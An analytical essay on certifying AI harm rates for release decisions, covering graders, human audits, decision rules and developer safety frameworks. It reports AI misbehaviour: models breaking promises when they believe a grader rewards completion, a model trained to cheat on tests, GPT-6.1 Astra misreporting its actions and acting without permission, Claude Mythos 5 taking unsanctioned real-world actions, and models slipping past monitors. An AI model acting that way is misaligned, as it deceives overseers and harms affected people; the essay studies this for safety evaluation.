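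Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied training directly. They wanted to know whether a model follows its developer's intentions or whatever it believes its grader rewards. Ordinary behaviour cannot settle this, because the grader usually rewards what the developer wants. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore created a conflict in four steps:

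1. Make two copies of the same model.
2. Train one copy on invented documents according to which the grader rewards completing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty.
3. Train the other copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies a coding task that they can complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor, and compare how often they break it.

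The snapshots came from a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Each percentage is based on about 300 trials.

| Snapshot | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A model that put the leadership's wishes first would have shown the opposite pattern. The gap in the grader's favour grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The blog post *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) reports that, in coding tests, the gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other. The trend is therefore specific to graders rather than a general increase in obedience.

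Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, before and after training that taught it to cheat on tests. The mean gap on a question of coding style rose from 33 to 86 points. The gap changed much less in the same comparison with another model, Kimi K2.5.

These results make it hard to certify honesty. Given a large enough sample, the late snapshot would pass a test with a 10% limit on broken promises if it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. It would fail badly if it believed the opposite. Held-out scenarios would not reveal this dependence, because the model would hold the same belief in all of them. Højmark and colleagues conclude that high scores on alignment tests may not distinguish aligned models from models that seek reward. The o3 snapshots had no safety training, so the experiments do not show that released models behave this way. The experiments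 also do not measure how many harms a grader misses.

### Separate graders

A developer can keep the test grader out of training, like held-out data, so that the candidate has no chance to learn that grader's particular mistakes.

Graders often make the same mistakes, however. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared a specialised judge with panels of language models at scoring text against written criteria. In 73 of the 84 cases where the specialised judge was confident but wrong, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer. If training left only harmful answers that the training grader had missed, and a test grader recognised only 11 of every 84 of them, a flagged rate of 0.1% would mean a harm rate of about 0.76%. This figure is only an illustration, because the study concerned scoring and not safety, but a developer should measure how often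 the two graders miss the same harms before relying on the second.

Separating the training and test graders also becomes less effective with repeated use. If the developer retrains the model each time it fails the test grader's check, until it passes, the developer has optimised it against both graders. A separate test grader also gives little protection against a model that tailors its output to whichever grader it predicts will score it.

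### Human audits

The most direct check is to have people grade a random sample of the candidate's answers, including those the automatic grader passed. If the grader flags 0.1% of answers but 0.5% are actually harmful, a random sample of 598 answers has a 95% chance of containing at least one harmful one, so a modest audit can reveal that the grader has stopped working.

Ameur and colleagues combine the automatic verdicts with the audit. In its simplest form, their estimate is:

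harm rate = average of (grader's verdict + correction / chance of audit)

The grader's verdict is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The correction is the human label minus the verdict, or zero if nobody audited the answer. If people audit 10% of answers at random, each correction counts ten times to account for the nine similar answers they did not read. The estimate is unbiased however bad the grader is, provided the human labels are right. In the simulation where a single correction for all agents left errors of up to 24.5 points, the audited estimates had a bias of less than 0.3 points.

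If an automatic grader might miss a harm completely, only the audited answers provide evidence about that harm. Certifying a 0.1% limit on it therefore still takes about 3,000 audited answers, so an audit doesn't make rare harms much easier to rule out. The grader mainly helps to measure the harms it can recognise.

Auditors also tend to look at results as they come in. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits and recalculated a standard 95% confidence interval after every case. The interval contained the true value at every look in only 53.5% of audits. A confidence sequence, a wider interval designed for repeated looks, did so in 99.5%. Its guarantee holds only if the developer leaves the model unchanged during the audit and draws the cases independently.

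Human graders make mistakes too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that a catch rate based on imperfect human labels measures agreement with the human, not accuracy. Suppose people recognise 60 of 100 harmful answers, and an automated grader catches 48 of those 60 but none of the other 40. Its catch rate appears to be 80% but is 48%. The paper gives a correction for cases where the human error rates are known and people and the grader err independently. The errors in this example aren't independent, because the grader misses everything that the people miss. People and the grader are likely to miss the same subtle errors in a long piece of code or a chemistry protocol.

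### Several constraints and unforeseen harms

A developer can cover more harms by adding constraints and test them all on the same set of answers. Thomas and colleagues give each constraint its own δ, the maximum allowed probability of returning a model that violates it. With ten constraints at 5% each, their definition would allow up to a 50% chance of returning a model that violates at least one. The developer can instead divide a total of 5% equally among the ten, as with repeated attempts, but each 1% limit then requires 528 clean conversations rather than 299.

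As with separate limits for different groups of users, the developer does not need to divide δ among the tests if it fixes all the limits in advance and returns a model only if that model passes every test. It does need to divide δ if it wants to publish ten upper bounds that all hold at once, or to enable each feature individually when the model passes the test for it.

More constraints also lead to more refusals. If test results were independent, a model that passes a single test 98% of the time would pass all ten of a set of such tests 82% of the time. Some constraints may conflict, as those on low and high blood sugar did for the simulated patient.

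A list of constraints, however long, leaves out the harms that nobody thought of. Yu and colleagues found that 170 of their 210 benchmarks (81%) tested only for known risks with predefined triggers. Another 33 searched for new forms of known risks, and two searched for entirely unforeseen risks. A developer can search conversations for misbehaviour not on its list, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.4, and then write a constraint for anything it finds. But the search can find only what the people or models conducting it recognise as misbehaviour.

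### Whether a partial certificate is better than none

A defender of the method can reply that a certified limit on some harms is better than an uncertified one. A developer without a certificate still has to choose which harms to measure and which grader to use, so it can make the same mistakes, and it also has no limit on sampling error. To issue a certificate, the developer has to write down the constraint, the grader and the population of inputs, so outsiders can see what is missing. The insulin experiment supports this reply. The constraint on low blood sugar prevented the harm it covered, and it was not the only cause of the increase in time with high blood sugar, because the standard algorithm increased that time too.

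The reply is less convincing when the developer trains hard against the constraint, because the remaining harm may shift to kinds that the grader misses. Even in the example above, the model did improve, since actual harm fell by half while the flagged rate fell eightfold. But it would be a mistake to quote 0.1% as its harm rate, or to cancel the human audit because the model had passed. Yu and colleagues warn that emphasizing known risks can create unwarranted confidence. Developers could reduce that danger by listing the harms a certificate omits next to the limit it certifies, but only 72 of the 210 benchmarks in the review specified their blind spots.

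## Using a certificate in a release decision

A developer with a valid certificate still has to decide whether to release the model. The developer can make a mistake by releasing a model that does too much harm or by holding back one that is acceptable. The right decision depends on how likely each mistake is and how bad its consequences would be.

### Weighing an unsafe release against a delay

Kaur turns this into a rule. Let P be the probability, given the test results, that the model's harm rate is too high. The expected cost of releasing is P times the cost of an unsafe release, and the expected cost of waiting is 1 − P times the cost of an unnecessary delay. The developer should release if the first is no greater than the second:

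P × cost of unsafe release ≤ (1 − P) × cost of delay

P / (1 − P) ≤ cost of delay / cost of unsafe release

The left side of the second line is the odds that the harm rate is too high. If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay, the odds must be at most 1 to 100, so P must be below about 1%.

The developer starts with its pre-test odds that the harm rate is too high, then multiplies them by a factor that depends on the test result. Kaur's factor compares a harm rate that is too high with an acceptable one half as large. With even starting odds and a cost ratio of 100, a clean result has to divide the odds by 100 to support release. That takes 915 independent trials if the higher rate is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. The table keeps the cost ratio at 100 and varies the starting odds.

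| Probability of the higher rate before the test | Clean trials needed, 1% against 0.5% | Clean trials needed, 0.01% against 0.005% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 201 |
| 10% | 478 | 48,156 |
| 50% | 915 | 92,097 |
| 90% | 1,351 | 136,038 |

Someone who starts with a probability slightly below 1% needs no test, so a confident developer could use the rule to justify skipping the test.

Apart from that case, the number of trials needed depends only weakly on costs and starting odds. If either is ten times higher, the developer needs only about 457 more clean trials to rule out a 1% rate. The harm rate matters far more, since ruling out a rate 100 times lower takes about 100 times as many trials. People whose cost estimates differ tenfold could still agree on a test large enough for both.

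A workable test has to allow some harmful answers, because acceptable models rarely produce none. A model with a harm rate of 0.5% has only about a 1% chance of getting through 915 trials without a harmful answer. With 4,000 prompts, starting odds of 1 to 1 and a cost ratio of 100, the rule permits release after at most 22 harmful answers, whereas the exact test of a 1% limit allows up to 29.

A model with a harmful-answer rate of 0.5% passes that exact test 98% of the time, and a model with a rate of 1% passes about 4.2% of the time. A decision-maker who learns only that the chatbot passed should therefore divide the odds that its rate is 1% rather than 0.5% by about 23, which is not enough to bring even odds down to 1 to 100. If the decision-maker also learns that the chatbot gave exactly 29 harmful answers, the odds stay close to their starting value, because the observed rate of 0.73%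 is roughly midway between the two candidate rates. For this reason, a developer should report the count along with the verdict.

### Who chooses the costs and the starting odds

A developer bears most of the losses from a delay, while other people bear most of the harm from a bad release. If the developer counts only a tenth of that harm, the cost ratio falls from 100 to 10, and the requirement falls from 915 clean trials to 458. In Kaur's example, a regulator chooses the ratio, which avoids this bias. The regulator would still have to compare different kinds of effects. If a chatbot would have a million conversations during the delay, a 1% harm rate would mean 5,000 more conversations with dangerous advice than a 0.5% rate, and the regulator would have to weigh these against a million people going without a better chatbot.

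The starting odds could come from the developer's record, such as the share of earlier candidates that turned out to exceed the limit. Where such records are scarce, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends estimating risks in coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, rather than as precise probabilities. Bands would be good enough for frequent harms, since a tenfold error in the starting odds changes the length of the test by only a few hundred trials. For a harm rate of 0.01%, the same error changes it by about 46,000 trials.

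### What developers' frameworks require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still listed as current on December 2 (Anthropic, 2026), sets out four capability thresholds. One is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. When a model reaches a threshold, the policy recommends that the developer make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm remains unlikely. It does not define a strong argument by a harm limit or a confidence level. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

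The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic also promises to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. This is the same comparison as in Kaur's rule, but without numbers.

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set more explicit conditions for deployment. The company could deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if the required safeguards were in place. The first condition became harder to judge as models improved. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that ruling out its threshold for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

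OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also built their frameworks around capability thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a model with high capability in a dangerous area. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a review of a safety case before the external launch of a model that has reached a critical capability level. Neither version states a maximum harm rate and a confidence level for a release.

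Such a process also produces conclusions in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that hidden and severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". It cites four lines of evidence, each of which makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them into a stronger conclusion is reasonable only if they would not all fail for the same reason, and a reader cannot calculate how much stronger the conclusion should be.

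### The withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra a few weeks before its planned launch. The model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest than its predecessors about which actions it had taken, and more likely to go ahead without the user's permission, sometimes with outside tools that might be unsafe. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

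OpenAI gave up less by refusing to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it had a good alternative. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month, as Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*.

A statistical test would probably not have changed the decision, since a developer does not need proof of harm to hold a model back. It could have shown outsiders how large the regression was and whether it was more than noise. For example, if the old model misreports its actions in 5 of 500 tasks and the new one in 10 of 500, two equally honest models would produce a gap at least that large, in that direction, about 15% of the time. With 40 and 80 misreports in 4,000 tasks each, chance is an implausible explanation for the gap.

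With a published limit, outsiders would also have known what the next model had to achieve. Jain describes the direction of the change but doesn't give the limit, so nobody outside OpenAI can check whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the limit that its predecessor failed to meet.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems, reviewed Anthropic's August report in two parts. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, as Anthropic had said. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

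A certificate could have supported some of the narrower claims, though it could not have bounded the probability of a catastrophe. Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities that would help them cause harm unnoticed. A developer can turn part of this claim into a countable constraint, such as a limit on the share of hidden sabotage tasks that a model completes without detection. The result would be convincing only if the model performed as well as it could, so the developer would also need a positive control.

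Monitoring of models inside the company is easier to certify. Jurkovic and colleagues suspected that it was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If Anthropic planted 299 randomly chosen sabotage attempts and its monitors flagged every one, it could state with 95% confidence that the monitors miss at most 1% of attempts of that kind. A capable model trying to avoid detection might make a different kind of attempt, which this guarantee would not cover.

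Either certificate would need renewal for each more capable model, and so does an agreement based on limited capability.

In November, METR reviewed the report's section on AI systems that speed up AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A statistical certificate could have added little here. Anthropic's main threshold for automated research concerns whether AI progress has doubled in speed, with automation as a plausible cause. There is only one history of AI progress, so there are no independent trials from which to calculate a bound.

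### A certificate as part of a safety case

A safety case can combine a statistical result with arguments about design, monitoring and misuse. Buhl and colleagues give an example of an overall objective such a case might have: the system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Demonstrating this from experience alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 30 million system-years without such an event. A certificate can therefore support only a smaller claim within the safety case, such as a limit on how often a filter lets dangerous answers through.

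The other parts of the argument are usually harder to quantify. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined part of a safety case about cyberattacks with seven components, all of which had to be true. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a reader would need about 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. They doubt that anyone could justify such high confidence in a component that requires judgement about uncertain future events.

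Reaching 99.3% confidence in the statistical bound is easy. Certifying a 1% harm limit takes 494 clean trials at 99.3% confidence, compared with 299 at 95%. More trials do not help answer other questions, such as whether the test represents deployment or whether the grader recognises the harm that matters. Suppose a decision-maker is 99.3% confident in the bound and 90% confident in each of the five other premises needed to justify a release. If the doubts are independent, overall confidence is only about 59%. This calculation simplifies by treating the confidence level as the probability that the bound is true, but a developer in this position clearly should not spend its money on a larger sample.

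Barrett and colleagues point out that confidence could be higher if several independent arguments supported the same claim. They also had language models play a panel of experts to estimate the probabilities. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but the models could all make the same mistake.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make a more basic criticism, based on safety engineering. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, they argue that safety cases for frontier AI concentrate too much on the moment of deployment. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers reduced its hazards throughout development, and test flights are one step among many. In their view, AI developers mostly argue that a system is safe because they could not find a problem at the end. This risks "paper safety", where documents are used to justify a decision but do not make the system safer.

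A certificate's proof does not depend on how the model was trained, so a model can pass the test without its developer understanding why it behaves acceptably. Passing alone gives no reason to expect the same behaviour on inputs that were missing from the test. Evidence about how the developer chose its data, training methods and safeguards could give such a reason, so the certificate should come at the end of that work and not replace it.

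A safety case also needs a harm limit that outsiders have reason to accept. Companies' published thresholds differ substantially, which makes them hard to compare. In 2026, researchers proposed harmonised thresholds for the whole industry, based on expected harm for cyber and biological misuse and on the observed rate of AI progress for automated research.

A regulator can convert an expected-harm threshold into a maximum rate of harmful answers, which a test can check. Suppose the regulator tolerates $10 million of expected damage a year from one kind of harmful answer, each such answer causes $1,000 of damage on average, and the model has a billion conversations a year. The model may then give 10,000 of these answers a year, or one in 100,000 conversations. Certifying that limit would take about 300,000 trials with no harmful answers. The average damage per answer is hard to estimate because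 a single answer that helped someone build a weapon could account for most of it, and nobody has a sample of such events.

### A gate for frequent, countable harms

The simplest way to use a certificate is to require one for release. This works best for harms that people can define and count, at limits of roughly one in 1,000 or higher, where a few thousand trials are enough. The developer also needs a sealed sample of recent requests, a grader with a measured catch rate, and an acceptable fallback. Dangerous medical advice from a chatbot and false reports by a coding agent about what it has done both meet these conditions reasonably well.

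Even a small test can justify withholding a model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of an AISI test. If the runs were independent, the lower 95% confidence bound on the rate is about 11%, so the model would have failed any limit of 10% or less. The rate applies only to this test, because the testers had disabled the usual safeguards against cyberattacks and given the model internet access.

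The gate covers only harms that happen often enough to be counted, which excludes catastrophes. Critics can object that the gate therefore covers the harms that matter least, although frequent harms still do a great deal of damage across a billion conversations. A developer that announces ten certified limits may also seem to have dealt with safety as a whole. The developer can reduce this danger of false reassurance by treating the gate as a necessary condition, so that a failure blocks the release and a pass only allows the rest of the assessment to continue.

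### A comparison with the current model

A developer can instead require that the new model be no worse than the current one, within a margin set in advance. Anthropic already has a requirement of this type, although not a statistical one. In its policy, it promises filters "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", the first version of its system for blocking dangerous requests. Because the standard is one fixed version, small losses cannot add up over many updates.

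Comparing the two models' rates has a practical advantage over setting an absolute limit, because the grader's mistakes cancel out if it catches the same share of harmful answers from both models and raises no false alarms. Running both models on the same recent conversations, as in Deployment Simulation, also removes differences between their inputs.

The test still needs a large sample when harm is uncommon. Suppose both models have a harm rate of 0.5%, and the developer wants to show with 95% confidence that the new one is at most 0.25 percentage points worse. The developer needs about 9,800 conversations per model for an 80% chance of passing.

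The reference model has to be acceptable itself. Even then, the comparison covers only tasks that both models can attempt. GPT-6.1 Astra was meant to finish long tasks that its predecessor could not, and an agent that gives up early has fewer chances to exceed its permissions. The two models might look equally safe on short tasks even if the new one does harm on work that the old one never reached. This is a serious limitation for frontier models, because new abilities are the main reason to release them. The developer would need a separate limit for the new tasks.

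### Limits that widen in a staged release

A developer can also start with few users and add more as it certifies lower harm rates. The following plan permits about 100 harmful conversations at each stage.

| Stage | Conversations allowed | Harm limit to certify first | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 3 | 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
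| 4 | 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

The developer must collect the first sample before release, but each stage then produces more than enough conversations for the next test. If the harm rate stays constant, the developer can use a δ of 5% at every stage without dividing it among the stages. This is because a model can receive a false certificate only if it passes the first test whose limit its harm rate exceeds, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

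Staging ties the size of the release to the strength of the evidence, and a refusal keeps the release at its current size instead of withdrawing the model. The drawbacks are in the later stages. A model that does harm in one conversation out of a million would still fail the last test about a quarter of the time, so the developer may prefer a larger sample that allows some failures. Someone also has to grade the 300,000 conversations in that test reliably.

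The plan's weak point is its assumption that later users resemble earlier ones. Early users are often enthusiasts or selected customers, while a person who plans to misuse the model has reason to wait until access is open and one more account attracts no attention. The developer can reduce ordinary differences between early and later users by admitting applicants at random, but attackers can still delay their misuse. Staging also works only if the developer can stop the release, so it offers no protection once the model's weights are public. If a harm is so severe that even one instance is unacceptable, a budget of 100 harmful conversations makes no sense at any stage.

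### Changing the limit after a failure

All three uses depend on the developer accepting a refusal, which can be expensive. Benton (2026) writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because falling behind would cost too much.

The easiest way to get a rejected model approved is to raise the limit it failed to meet. If a chatbot gives 32 harmful answers to 4,000 prompts, the upper confidence bound is 1.07%, so the chatbot fails at a limit of 1% but would pass at 1.1%. A developer that is allowed to raise the limit after seeing the data can pass any model. The 1.07% bound remains valid because it is calculated without using the limit, so publishing the bounds makes such changes easier to notice.

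Companies have changed their own commitments before. In its first policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It substantially rewrote the policy in version 3.0, in February 2026. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones set the pace. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises that many people had relied on for important decisions. Anthropic may be right about the risk to the world as a whole, but its argument applies equally to any refusal that a developer imposes on itself.

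Companies have recently held some models back. OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra, and in November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In both cases, the company's leaders agreed with the decision. These cases provide no evidence about what happens when leaders disagree with a test result, which is when a binding refusal matters.

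### Registration and disclosure

Kaur recommends that developers register the harm categories, the rates they aim to detect, the sampling plan and the decision criteria before deciding whether to release a system. For a certificate, the record should also specify δ, the grader, the number of attempts allowed and the consequence of a refusal. If publishing these details would help attackers, a developer could deposit the record with an auditor instead.

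Kaur also proposes a reporting template, to be completed for each harm category. Its main fields are:

- the unit of a trial, the number of trials and the number of harmful outcomes
- the number of answers per prompt and how strongly results within a group are related
- the upper confidence bound, with and without a correction for related prompts
- the cost ratio and starting odds behind the decision
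- how often the same procedure finds harm in a model known to be dangerous, and in an acceptable one
- the strongest claim that the result supports

Most of this requires no new measurements, yet only one result in the nine public reports that Kaur reviewed included even the exact counts. The template itself omits the number of earlier candidates that failed, which a reader needs to know to judge a pass.

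Confidentiality is a weaker reason for withholding the figures behind a certificate than for withholding other kinds of evidence. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. A certificate's sample size, number of failures and limit would give competitors almost no such help. The test prompts must stay secret, but an auditor can describe how they were drawn.

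### Outside auditors and binding refusals

An auditor could hold the sealed data, run the model, arrange the grading and tell the developer only whether the model passed. This would keep the data usable for a planned series of attempts and prevent the developer from training on the test. The auditor would also need to be free to publish a failure. For the October review of its risk report, Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although Jurkovic and colleagues say it removed nothing.

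Anthropic's current policy sets stricter terms for a full external review. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and they may publish what they like, including criticism, as long as they protect confidential information. But an ordinary release would not trigger a review by itself. The policy requires one in only two cases. The first is when a report covers models that have crossed the threshold for automated AI research and its public version omits important information. The second is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also approves the choice of reviewers, requests a review, which may be private.

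Outside audits are about to become more common. Reuters reported in December 2026 (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

The auditors will need something definite to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of auditing is premature because companies do not make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. A registered certificate is such a claim, since an auditor can check the sample, repeat the calculation and regrade some of the answers. However, Cotra is concerned about the loss of human control over AI, and a certificate can cover only parts of that problem, such as a monitor's catch rate. If auditors concentrate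 on claims that are easy to verify, they may neglect the risks that matter most.

The agreement with the White House is voluntary, so an auditor could report that a company had released a model after a failed test but could not prevent the release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would include risk assessments, testing, auditing and evaluators who work inside the companies. To make a refusal binding, such a law would also have to name the tests that can block a release and bar the developer from overruling them. Under Anthropic's present policy, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision.
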